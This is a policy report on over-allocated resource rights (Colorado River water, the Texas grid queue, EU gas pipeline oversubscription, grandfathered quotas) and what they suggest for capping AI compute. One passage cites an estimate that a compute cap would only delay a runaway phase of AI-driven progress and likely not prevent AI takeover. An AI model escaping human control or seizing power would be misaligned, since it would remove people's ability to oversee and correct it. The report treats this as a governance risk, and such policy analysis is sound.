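# Over-Allocated Rights and Buybacks: Lessons for Capping AI Compute

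## What a cap on total use is, and what over-allocation means

A cap on total use is a legal limit on how much of a resource its users may together consume in a given period. Governments cap the water farms and towns pump from a river, the fish a fleet lands and the carbon dioxide power stations emit. They usually divide the total among users by issuing rights (permits, licences, quotas or entitlements), each of which lets its holder use a stated part. In many places governments have over-allocated, meaning they have issued rights to use more than the resource can sustain. One remedy is a buyback, in which a government or an industry pays holders to give up some of their rights.

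Several writers have proposed a similar cap on the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. No such cap exists yet, so rivers and fisheries offer some of the closest evidence on what happens when a government issues rights to a limited total, finds that it has issued too many, and tries to get them back.

### The safe level, the cap and the right

A capped system involves three quantities. The first is the safe aggregate level, the largest total use that a resource or a society can bear without unacceptable harm. People have to estimate this level and judge which harms are unacceptable. The second is the cap, the limit on total use set in law. The third is the total use that individual rights allow. If all goes well, officials estimate the safe level, set the cap at or below it, and issue rights that add up to no more than the cap.

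Australian water policy has this structure. According to the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, water plans set how much water users may extract under different conditions, and entitlements give users a right to extract it. The 2004 *Intergovernmental Agreement on a National Water Initiative*, between the federal government, four states and two territories, defines each part. The safe level is the "environmentally sustainable level of extraction", beyond which extraction would compromise key environmental assets, or the functioning of ecosystems and the productive base of the resource. The cap corresponds to the "consumptive pool", the amount of water that a water plan makes available for private use. A right is an ongoing share of that pool.

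A cap can be set at a level other than the safe one. In the Murray–Darling Basin, the large river system of south-eastern Australia, governments introduced a limit called the Cap. According to the Bureau of Meteorology, it aims to hold yearly diversions in most valleys to what users would have diverted at the 1993–94 level of development, and it did not limit groundwater pumping. The Cap was therefore based on how far irrigation had grown by that date, and this method did not ensure that the rivers could sustain the diversions it allowed. The government introduced "sustainable diversion limits" only with the Basin Plan of November 2012, which set them for 29 surface-water units and 66 groundwater units, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Murray–Darling Basin*.

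Even officials who aim for the safe level may not know whether they have reached it. New Zealand requires its regional councils to set a minimum flow for each river, below which pumping must stop, and a maximum combined rate at which users may take water. Booker (2016), in *Definition and calculation of freshwater quantity over-allocation*, asked how far such limits protect the rivers and concluded that the question "may be impossible (or very expensive) to answer definitively". Many small withdrawals go unrecorded, and groundwater pumping drains nearby streams by amounts that are hard to estimate. A river's health also depends on nutrients, temperature and invasive species, so it can fail its ecological targets for reasons unrelated to pumping.

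A second problem is that the rights may not be tied to the cap. A council may write a minimum flow into its plan while older permits contain no condition that refers to it. In Canterbury, a heavily irrigated region of New Zealand, Booker found that only about 22 per cent of permits were linked to conditions at a control site. Most permit holders had no duty under their permits to stop taking water when the river fell to the minimum flow.

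### Over-allocation and overuse

The rest of this report uses the following example. Suppose a government has issued rights to 1,000 units of water a year from one river. The holders pump 800 units, but the river can safely supply only 700.

Rights and use are connected by an identity. If holder *i* has a right of size *rᵢ* and uses a fraction *fᵢ* of it, then

total use = *r₁f₁* + *r₂f₂* + … + *rₙfₙ*

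Here the rights sum to 1,000 and the average fraction, weighted by the size of each right, is 0.8. (The identity covers only use within rights. Water that people take without a right, or beyond one, comes on top.)

Pumping exceeds the river's safe level of 700 units by 100, so use must fall by 100 units to end the overuse. Over-allocation is the amount by which rights exceed the safe level. It is 300 units here, because holders could lawfully pump 1,000. A wet year might reduce pumping to 650 units, which would end the overuse but leave the over-allocation at 300.

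The *Intergovernmental Agreement on a National Water Initiative* makes the same distinction. A system is "overallocated" if holders could extract more than the sustainable level once their entitlements are fully developed, and "overused" if they actually extract more than that level. A system can also be overused without being overallocated, if poor monitoring lets people take more than the plan allows.

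New Zealand's national policy uses one word for both conditions. As Booker describes it, a river is over-allocated if the council has allocated water beyond a limit, or if use is so high that the river no longer meets its objectives. Suppose that holders of the 1,000 units pumped only 600 and the council had set its limit at 1,000. The river would pass both of New Zealand's tests, provided it met its objectives at that level of pumping, but it would fail the Australian one, since the rights still add up to more than the safe level. The New Zealand test has a practical advantage, because a legal limit is a known number and the safe level is an estimate. But it can miss rights beyond the safe level that holders aren't yet using. For judging how many rights a government should issue, the Australian definition seems better, and "over-allocation" has that meaning from here on.

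Whether an excess of rights on paper matters depends on how much of each right its holder uses, which is rarely all of it. Booker reports that holders leave the vast majority of New Zealand's permits partly unused. Some keep a permit as a back-up for drinking water or for a possible later switch from crops to dairy farming, and even active irrigators need less water in some months than in others. A latent right is one that its holder does not use but could use or sell. The river described above has 200 units of latent rights. In fishing the term is latency, which WhichFish, an Australian seafood website, defines as capacity that is authorised but not currently in use. High latency can indicate that fishers expect poor profits.

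These reasons for holding back can disappear, sometimes for many holders at once. Warm, dry weather increases demand for irrigation water and reduces the river's flow, so holders tend to use a larger fraction of their rights just when the river can least supply it. Trade also increases use, because holders who don't need their water can sell it to those who do. The Parliament of Australia's *Water buybacks and water trading*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry into the Murray–Darling, describes "sleeper" licences, whose holders use none of their water in a year, and "dozer" licences, whose holders use very little. In a pilot scheme for trade between states, 99 per cent of the 9.5 billion litres traded had previously gone unused by the sellers.

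When a latent right comes into use, who loses depends on the cap. The committee's evidence indicates that where a cap effectively limits total diversions, the extra use makes supply less reliable for other right-holders. Where the cap is ineffective or absent, the extra water is likely to come out of what was left for the environment. In the example, with no effective cap, use could rise from 800 to 1,000 units without the government issuing any new rights.

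### What kind of right, and how holders come by it

A right can be for a fixed quantity, which stays the same when the cap changes, or for a share, which is a percentage of the cap. For example, suppose a farm holds a tenth of a river's rights and the government cuts the cap to 700 units. If the farm's right is for a fixed 100 units, its claim stays at 100 until the government changes the right or buys it. If the right is for a share, the claim falls to 70, and everyone else's falls in proportion. The Australian agreement of 2004 adopted shares as its general rule, with a separate volume allocated to each share every season. A government using shares can still over-allocate by setting the cap too high, but it can correct the error by changing the cap alone.

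Governments often hand out the first rights by grandfathering, which means giving them free to existing users in proportion to past use, or exempting those users from a new rule. If past use already exceeded the safe level, rights that match past use will also exceed it.

A buyback uses public or industry money to buy rights and retire them. In fisheries, the common aim is to remove fishermen and their vessels permanently from a particular fishery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing*. Australia's water programme bought only from willing sellers and used the water for the environment. Such programmes are needed because rights are hard to withdraw in other ways. The parties to the 2004 agreement promised substantial progress by 2010 on all overallocated or overused systems. The National Water Commission, which monitored them, reported in *The National Water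 Initiative* (2011) that they had not kept this promise.

### Computing power as a thing to cap

"Compute", short for computing power, means both the chips and other hardware that run AI systems and the amount of work that hardware does. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

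An AI developer uses compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from large quantities of data, and the operations this takes are the model's training compute. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when it calculates an answer to a person's question. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference can eventually use more compute in total than training did, by several orders of magnitude according to the article.

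Because chips differ in speed, stocks of hardware are commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would provide the same capacity. A chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. H100-equivalents are like the size of a pump, and FLOP are like the volume of water pumped. As with the river, the work done equals the capacity installed, times the hours available, times the fraction of capacity in use. A law could cap either capacity or work, but under a cap on capacity, work could still rise if owners used a larger fraction of their chips' capacity.

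The case for capping compute rather than another input to AI is mostly practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with the other main technical inputs, data and algorithms. People can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier or government can keep them from a particular user. Large-scale training is also hard to hide, because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. A few companies dominate the key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the making of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so a regulator would have few suppliers to watch.

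Counting compute is also feasible, in part because companies already do it for their own purposes. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) describes compute as "metered, logged and billed", and cloud providers track it by the chip-hour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every workload with its chip-hours and type of chip, so that an auditor can weight the hours by chip type and add them up. Deciding what to include is harder. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run of a model's main training phase, whereas the European Union's AI Act also includes such things as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the same model can have two different totals.

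Compute is easy to count, but that does not make it a good measure of danger. Christoph, who favours tradable permits, concedes that "compute is not harm", and Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models could be dangerous even with little compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

### Thresholds are not caps

AI laws already refer to amounts of compute, but they set thresholds rather than cap total use. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats it as a filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first threshold, but President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for another. California's legislature passed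 a bill that contained one, but the governor vetoed it. The American and European rules attached duties such as reporting, testing a model's capabilities and monitoring incidents.

A threshold applies to each user separately and doesn't limit the number of users. Suppose officials required every farm that pumps more than 50 units a year from the river to file a report. Twenty farms pumping 49 units each would take 980 units, 280 more than the river can bear, and none would have to file one.

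Current AI laws use thresholds of this kind. They do not limit total compute use or issue rights to a share of it, and a licence is not such a right. *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* (The News International, November 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that would require American labs to get federal permission for development above a threshold that officials could keep revising. The permit would determine whether a given lab may proceed, but not how much compute all labs may use together. No government has over-issued compute rights or has any to buy back, so for now the question is how to design a cap.

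A cap on AI compute would also have to be set without knowing a safe level. Hydrologists can measure a river's flow and count its fish, and they still disagree about how much water can safely be taken. No one has measured how much AI compute a society can bear, and it is not clear what such a measurement would involve. The proposals also differ on what to limit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan to cap the production of compute, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap inference and leave training alone, and Christoph would cap the training runs that a regulator judges high-stakes.

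People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much is enough. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation to slow but not stop the most advanced development. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the Ban Superintelligence Act, replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Even people who propose a specific cap may not claim that it would be enough to make AI safe. Larsen and Dean estimate roughly that a 15 per cent cap on the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway phase of AI-driven AI progress by a year. They call that "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and propose it as a way to gain time for stricter policy.

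## How more rights come to be issued than a resource can bear

Governments usually over-allocate by accident. Some overestimate what a resource can supply, and some accept claims faster than they can check them. Others issue a sensible number of rights, but the resource later shrinks. Occasionally a seller issues too many rights on purpose, planning to buy back the excess, and this works well under certain conditions.

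### Misjudged supply: the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the south-western United States and Mexico. In 1922 seven states and the federal government negotiated the Colorado River Compact, which divides the river between an Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, Wyoming, Utah and New Mexico) and a Lower Basin (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026), the Compact gave each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. These amounts add up to 16.5 million acre-feet, and the Compact lets the Lower Basin increase its use by another million.

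The negotiators thought the river could supply this much. The Congressional Research Service puts the yearly flow they assumed at 16.4 million acre-feet. The Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) puts it at about 18 million, the estimated average for 1906 to 1921. On either figure the rights roughly matched the river, but the record was short and those years turned out to be wet. Flow averaged about 14.6 million acre-feet from 1906 to 2024 and only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024, by the Congressional Research Service's count. (The Interior Department gives 12.9 million for the later period.)

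Rights therefore exceed recent flow by about 4 million acre-feet a year. Overuse is smaller because many rights go unused. The Upper Basin used an average of only 3.8 million of its 7.5 million acre-feet a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the Interior Department. Total use still exceeded supply. The Congressional Research Service reports that yearly use fell from 13.8 million acre-feet in 2021 to 13.3 million in 2024, while flow over those years averaged about 11.9 million.

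The Lower Basin's yearly reports also record the water that users divert but not the water that evaporates on the way. Evaporation and riverside plants took about 1.3 million acre-feet a year there between 2017 and 2021. The Compact didn't settle the rights of Native American tribes. By 2020 tribes held rights to divert about 3.4 million acre-feet, and earlier studies found that they used just over half of what they held. Eleven tribes have further, unquantified claims. Tribal water comes out of the states' allocations, so it doesn't add to the 16.5 million, but other users will have less if the tribes begin to use all of it.

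The error hurt no one for a long time because the river has two very large reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell. Use has exceeded inflow in most years since 2000, and users have made up the difference from storage. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, did not begin reducing deliveries to Arizona, Nevada and Mexico until 2020. By October 2026 Lake Mead was 27 per cent full and Lake Powell 22 per cent, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*.

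*The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (FOX 13 News, 2026) reports that the old operating agreements expired at the start of October 2026. The seven states had not agreed on new ones, but the Interior Department (2026) had already adopted a framework for 2027 to 2036 on 21 August. Under it, the department expects to set operating rules two years at a time. The first set cuts deliveries to the Lower Basin by 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028. Later sets could cut up to 3 million a year, according to *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Hart. Mexico will take 250,000 acre-feet less under its treaty, and the upstream states face no cuts for now, according to WTOP News' *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge* (2026). Nevada has sued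 over the plan, and Arizona has joined the suit, arguing that the Upper Basin owes the Lower Basin water and that the government has failed to make it deliver.

The three Lower Basin states have proposed to split the cut, with Arizona giving up 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. California has had trouble finding its share. The Imperial Irrigation District, a farm district in the south of the state, is the largest user of Colorado River water in the West and has rights to 2.6 million acre-feet dating from 1901. The states sent the federal government a draft deal in late November, but Imperial is not part of it, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026). The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, may have to give up most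 or all of the 440,000 acre-feet. KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) reported in November that Metropolitan had offered to pay farm agencies to share the cut and that they had not accepted.

Payment had worked better when more federal money was available. In 2024 the Lower Basin states agreed to save 3 million acre-feet between 2023 and 2026, and the federal government agreed to pay for 2.3 million of them. According to the Interior Department, Imperial's agreement was worth about $589.2 million for up to 700,000 acre-feet over three years, or roughly $840 an acre-foot. In July 2026 Metropolitan agreed to leave up to 200,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead at $325 an acre-foot, according to Water Online's *Metropolitan Partners With Federal Government To Help Water Levels* (2026).

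Federal spending on conservation across five programmes has since fallen from $675 million in the 18 months before President Trump's second term to $200 million in the first 18 months of that term, according to a study described in KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026). The Interior Department counts more than $3 billion of investment in the Lower Basin since January 2025, but this seems to be a broader category that includes storage and treatment works. Businesses and environmental groups have asked for $2 billion in new federal money.

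These payments rent water for a few seasons and leave the rights in place, so the basin has spent a good deal of money and still has about as many rights as before. The state of Colorado's new programme has the same limit. It would pay farmers and others to save 50,000 acre-feet in the year from October 2026, and an official quoted in KUNC's *Colorado has a new, voluntary program to conserve Colorado River water* (2026) said the state was "not contemplating permanent reductions". Some earlier savings are themselves claims on the river, because since 2007 Lower Basin users have been able to store conserved water in Lake Mead and withdraw it later. By the end of 2024 such water made up about a third of the lake.

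### Claims that arrive faster than officials can check them: the Texas grid

The capacity of Texas's grid is reasonably well known, but future demand for it is not. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, has never had to meet demand much above 90 gigawatts. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that by August 2026 companies had asked ERCOT to connect more than 1,800 projects that would together draw more than 474 gigawatts, and that about 90 per cent of the projects were data centres.

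A place in this queue is a request and carries no right to power, so Texas has not over-allocated its grid. But an agency that approved requests as they came in, without checking them against capacity or each other, would soon grant more rights than the grid could supply. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, has said that much of the requested load "will not actually come here".

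On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in Texas's grid connection queue. Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). The same day, ERCOT responded by pausing "Batch Zero", its first group study of large power users, which was to work out how much electricity each project could have. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

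ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September gives some idea of how much of the queue was speculative. It excluded from Batch Zero 373 projects that had requested 302.2 gigawatts, about three-fifths of the total. An exclusion doesn't prove that a project was speculative, and some developers have disputed theirs. ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in a top tier and 158 projects with 127.9 gigawatts in a second. The top tier alone would add load equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand.

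ERCOT then had to verify that the remaining projects were ready to build, by asking for documents such as permits and a lease or deed. It also sent 461 data centres a survey of about 130 questions, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits for data centres, as FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reported. That pause ended in mid-November. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports are due by 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

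Queues like this fill up because a place is cheap and might become valuable. Suppose an early place is worth *V* to a company if its project goes ahead, the chance of this is *p*, and applying costs *c*. The company gains by applying whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. If *V* is $10 million and *c* is $100,000, applying is worthwhile for any project with more than a 1 per cent chance of going ahead. A company that needs one data centre may apply at five sites and build at whichever connects first, so the queue includes five times the capacity it needs. As the queue lengthens, latecomers wait longer and an early place becomes more valuable, so others have more reason to apply early.

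A deposit changes this calculation. If the company forfeits a deposit *d* when its project fails, it applies only if

*pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*

With a deposit of $2 million, the project in the example is worth applying for only if it has at least a 17.5 per cent chance of being built. With $3 million, the chance must be at least about 24 per cent, so the company with five sites, each with a 20 per cent chance, no longer gains by applying for all five. The deposit mostly deters applicants who expect to withdraw, since a company sure of building loses nothing. Applicants who withdraw have to forfeit it, because a fully refundable deposit costs them only the interest. A large deposit can also keep out small firms that are serious but short of cash.

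Use-it-or-lose-it rules apply later, taking back capacity that a holder has left idle. But a holder can keep a right by using it wastefully. A farmer who will lose unused water has a reason to irrigate a field that doesn't need it, and the rule then turns latent rights into real use. Applying such a rule before use begins is safer, for example by cancelling a developer's place in the queue if the developer has no site by a certain date.

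Texas is considering both devices. In November the commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which a large user would pay the full cost of its own connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the peak demand it had contracted for. A company that reserved 300 megawatts and used 100 would pay for some of the capacity it left idle. ERCOT could also reallocate a user's capacity in specified circumstances. The staff asked whether to forbid companies from transferring the contract, which would make it harder to profit by reserving capacity for resale. None of these measures limits the total capacity reserved, so if enough serious projects remain, their claims will still exceed what the grid can carry and someone will have to refuse some of them.

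Checking claims is a problem wherever rights depend on what applicants report. Fishermen, for instance, may exaggerate their past catches when their quotas will depend on those catches.

### A safe level that falls

Even a regulator who measures the supply correctly and checks every claim can end up with too many rights if the safe level later falls. The Colorado figures make it possible to separate this cause from the original mistake. If flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet over 1906–2024 and 12.4 million over the last 25 of those years, it must have averaged about 15.2 million from 1906 to 1999. Rights of 16.5 million would therefore have been about 1.3 million too high even if the negotiators had known the whole century's flow. On this rough reckoning, the other 2.8 million of today's gap, about two-thirds of the total, comes from the fall in flow since 1999, after the states had divided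 the river.

The split is approximate, since it counts the river's whole flow as safe to use and some of the decline may be natural variation. But the Bureau of Reclamation expects the decline in runoff to continue and possibly worsen, partly because of warmer temperatures. Better data in 1922 would have reduced the problem but not prevented it.

The form of the rights determines who bears such a decline. In the Lower Basin, the law gives California 4.4 million acre-feet, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 300,000, and these amounts stay the same in a dry year unless the federal government declares a shortage. The Upper Basin states weren't sure how much water would remain after they met their downstream obligations, so in 1948 they mostly used percentages: 51.75 for Colorado, 23 for Utah, 14 for Wyoming and 11.25 for New Mexico. These shares shrink with the river. Utah's river commissioner told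 FOX 13 News that his state is cut back "by the fact we don't have snow in the mountains".

The safe level can also fall while the resource stays the same, because people learn more about the harm or become less willing to accept it. In the example of the river with 1,000 units of rights and a safe level of 700, suppose biologists find that fish need 50 more units than previously thought. The safe level falls to 650 and the over-allocation grows from 300 to 350, although officials have issued no new rights. With carbon dioxide, a country may have issued permits that matched its climate target and then adopted a stricter target as the evidence of damage improved. For AI compute, the safe level could fall because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

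### Over-issue on purpose: EU gas pipelines

It can make sense to issue rights that add up to more than the limit, as the European Union's gas rules allow. Companies that ship gas between countries book "firm" pipeline capacity, which the operator guarantees. They often book more than they use, so a pipeline can be fully booked while some of its capacity goes unused. In 2012 the European Commission adopted rules to address this problem, including a scheme called "oversubscription and buy-back".

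The operator first calculates the technical capacity, the most gas the pipeline can reliably carry, and recalculates it as conditions such as temperature and expected consumption change. It uses past flows to estimate how much booked capacity shippers are likely to leave unused. It also estimates how likely it is to have to buy capacity back and at what cost, and uses these estimates to decide how much extra to sell. The national regulator has to approve the scheme. The operator sells the extra capacity as firm, so the buyers get the same guarantee as everyone else.

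Shippers tell the operator in advance how much gas they plan to send. If their plans exceed the pipeline's capacity, the operator checks whether another solution, such as rerouting gas, would cost less than buying capacity back. If not, it asks shippers to offer capacity back at a price and buys what it needs. The regulator decides how the operator and the network's users share the income from the extra sales and the cost of the buybacks. An operator that bears part of the cost has a reason not to sell too much.

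A made-up example shows how a pipeline operator would choose how much extra capacity to sell. Suppose the pipeline can carry 100 units a day and shippers have booked all 100. They use 80 units on nine days in ten and 95 on the tenth. The operator can sell extra capacity for €1 a unit per day, the buyers will use all of it, and buying capacity back costs €6 a unit. For simplicity, the operator keeps all the income and bears all the cost.

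If the operator sells 20 extra units, flows are exactly 100 on ordinary days. On the tenth day shippers want to send 115, so it buys back 15. Over ten days it earns €200 and pays €90. If it sells 25 extra units, it also has to buy back 5 on every ordinary day, and it earns €250 but pays €390. One more unit is worth selling as long as its price is higher than the buyback price multiplied by the chance of having to buy it back. The operator never has to buy back the first five extra units, because the original holders leave that much unused even on the tenth day. For the next 15 units the chance is one in ten, so the expected cost is 60 cents each a day. The operator has to buy back any units beyond 20 every day, at a cost of €6 each.

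### When over-issue is sound

The gas scheme depends on shortfalls being brief, predictable and reversible. The operator buys back a day's capacity and can sell it again the next day. Shippers announce their plans before the gas flows, so the operator can measure a shortfall in advance. A shipper who gives up capacity for a day loses some money, but the pipeline is undamaged. The scheme also depends on the operator paying for at least part of its own mistakes, and on holders who will sell at short notice and won't all want their capacity at once. If a cold spell makes every shipper use its full booking, past averages are a poor guide and the buyback price could rise steeply.

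The Colorado meets almost none of these conditions. Its shortfall has lasted for 26 years, and water stored in the reservoirs hid it for much of that time. Dry weather raises demand from many farms at once. The people who agreed to the Compact are long dead, and taxpayers have paid for most of the recent water savings. The Lower Basin now needs rights holders to give up water, but the largest of them has stayed out of the deal.

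Electricity for data centres could come closer to meeting the conditions. Demand on a grid exceeds supply for hours at a time, and meters record it. Most computing work can be paused for an afternoon with little lasting harm. A grid operator might reasonably connect more data centres than it could supply on the hottest afternoon, if the contracts let it pay some of them to shut down for those hours and the shutdown equipment worked.

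The argument does not hold when exceeding the limit does irreversible harm. In the gas example, a one-in-ten chance of a shortfall was worth taking because the cost was €6 a unit and one day's shortfall did not carry over to the next. The risk of permanent harm accumulates over time. If a level of use carries a 1 per cent chance of irreversible damage each year, and the years are independent, the chance of damage within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A later buyback could not reverse the damage, so the expected cost has to include the value of whatever is permanently lost.

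The Colorado River may provide an example of harm that buybacks can't undo. The Grand Canyon holds the last large source population of the humpback chub, a threatened fish, according to an environmental group that sued the federal government in December 2026. La Nación's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* explains that smallmouth bass, which eat young chub, live in the warm water near the top of Lake Powell. As the lake falls, that water gets closer to the dam's turbine intakes, and more bass pass through to breed downstream. The government's own wildlife agency has warned that the bass could threaten the chub's recovery. The harm may still be avoidable. Releases of cooler water stopped the bass from spawning in 2024 and 2025, but the Bureau of Reclamation did not use them in 2026. If the bass become established, buying back water rights might refill the lake, but it wouldn't remove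 the bass from the canyon.

Some of the harms people fear from AI are of this kind. A regulator could issue too many compute permits, discover that a developer had used them to train a dangerous model, and buy the permits back. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, people can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and a buyback would not retrieve the copies. The regulator would also lack the gas operator's advance notice, unless developers had to declare their training runs beforehand and someone could tell from the declarations which runs were dangerous.

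## Why early users get rights free and keep them

When a government decides to cap a resource, people are usually already using it. Farmers have drilled wells and fishermen have bought boats, and they will fight a cap that leaves them with nothing. Governments often win them over by giving them the first rights free. This makes the cap easier to introduce but harder to tighten. The rights soon have a market price, and by the time a government wants them back, many holders have paid that price for theirs.

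### Dividing rights by past use

To grandfather rights, officials choose a base period, such as a single year or the average of several, and find out how much each user took in it. If user *i* took *eᵢ*, then

share of user *i* = *eᵢ* / (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*)

and the user's right is this share multiplied by the cap.

The term "grandfathering" comes from southern American states in the late 1800s, which made voters pass literacy tests or pay poll taxes but exempted anyone whose grandfather had voted. This let poor white people vote and kept most black people from voting. The term now covers many kinds of preference for existing users. Costello and Grainger (2022) report in *Grandfathering with Anticipation* that almost all natural resource markets allocate the first rights by past use. American sulphur dioxide permits and the first phase of the European Union's carbon market worked in much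 the same way.

Economists have often treated the choice of formula as a question of who gets the money. According to an argument that goes back to Ronald Coase, if holders can trade freely, the rights will end up with whoever values them most, no matter who receives them first. Costello and Grainger accept this for the period after trading begins, but users who expect the formula will change their behaviour before then.

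Suppose two farms, A and B, each pump 400 units a year from a river. The government plans to cap pumping at 700 units and divide the rights according to each farm's share of pumping in a base year. If neither farm changes its behaviour, each gets a right to 350 units. But if A learns that next year will be the base year and pumps 600 units, its share rises to 600/1,000, so it gets 420 units and B gets 280.

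A has little use for the extra water. Say it loses $5 on each of the 200 extra units, or $1,000 in all, and a right to one unit is worth $10 a year. A has gained a right to 70 more units, worth $700 a year for as long as the system lasts, or $14,000 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

For a cap of *C*, each extra unit that A pumps in the base year raises its right by

*C* × *e*(B) / (*e*(A) + *e*(B))²

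which at the start is 700 × 400 / 800², or about 0.44 units a year. A small farm among many gains even more from an extra unit, because its own pumping barely raises the total. Its right would grow by nearly 700/800, or 0.875 units.

B can make the same calculation. If both farms pump 600 units, each still gets 350. Each has wasted $1,000, and the river has lost 400 units more than usual. The result is worse if officials issue rights equal to base-year use without scaling them down to the cap. They would then issue 1,200 units of rights. If the river's safe level is 700, the over-allocation would be 500 units, compared with 100 without the race.

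Costello and Grainger estimated how large this effect might be by modeling fishing on the high seas, using satellite tracking data from 4,898 firms. When the firms in the model expected grandfathering, fish stocks fell substantially below the level they would have reached with no prospect of regulation. The market is hypothetical, so the result depends on how well the model describes real firms. But fishermen do react to rules before they take effect. McDermott and colleagues, whom Costello and Grainger cite, found that fishing in an area more than doubled after the announcement that it would become a marine reserve.

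### Removing the reason to race

The simplest remedy is to choose a base period that ended before anyone expected a cap. A farm can't change how much water it pumped three years ago. The European Union instead announced its carbon market in 2001 and opened it in 2005, with permits based on emissions from 2001 to 2004. Costello and Grainger say this may have led firms to emit more in those years, though they don't measure the effect.

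They also doubt that early base periods will keep working. So many governments have introduced tradable rights that users of almost any unregulated resource can guess that their resource might be next. Officials may also have no records from before the policy, since people rarely measure emissions or groundwater pumping until a law requires it. Records are less of a problem for AI compute, but a company that took proposals for compute permits seriously and expected grandfathering would have a reason to buy chips sooner. Companies have plenty of other reasons to buy chips, so it would be hard to tell whether any had done this.

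Another remedy is a benchmark, under which a user's right equals its output multiplied by a standard rate. If the standard is two units of water per tonne of grain, a farm that grows 175 tonnes gets 350 units, however much it actually pumped. The farm can no longer gain rights by flooding its fields, but it can by growing more grain, so a benchmark can replace a race to use the resource with a race to produce. In the European carbon market, plants had to produce a minimum amount to qualify for free permits, and Branger and colleagues (2015) found that firms raised output strategically to reach it. In simulations, Neuhoff and colleagues (2006) found that a single uniform benchmark distorted behaviour least among the rules they compared.

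A government can also auction the rights. Past users then get no free rights, and the public gets the money. Officials also don't have to decide who deserves what, which can lead to favouritism. When Britain gave out its first carbon permits, firms could appeal against their allocations. Rode (2021) found that firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their relative shares on average.

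The usual objection to auctions is political: existing users would have to pay for something they had been getting free, and they may be strong enough to block the cap. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) argued that free permits may have been a necessary concession in the American sulphur programme. Costello and Grainger propose a compromise called "Reverse-Grandfathering", which still gives existing users free rights but gives more to those who use less beforehand. In their fishing model, stocks began to recover before the market opened. The scheme requires users to believe the promise and officials to measure use in advance, and some heavy users would still prefer ordinary grandfathering.

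### Whether past use deserves a reward

The fairness argument for grandfathering is that existing users broke no law. A farmer who planted an orchard when anyone could pump had no warning that the water would later require a permit, and dividing the water equally among everyone in the district might kill the trees. In *Grandfathering*, Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019) looked at cases ranging from old village commons to climate negotiations and concluded that grandfathering can harm sustainability but is sometimes the only possible mechanism. A badly divided cap could well be better than no cap at all.

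Critics call grandfathering a reward for past harm, because the company that polluted most gets the most permits, while newcomers have to buy theirs from it. Grandfathering also penalises anyone who cut back early. Suppose farm B had installed efficient sprinklers before the base year and reduced its pumping from 400 units to 200. It would get a right to only 233 units, while A, which had done nothing, would get 467, more than it had ever pumped. Damon and colleagues likewise argue that grandfathering removes the incentive to reduce use before a regulation arrives.

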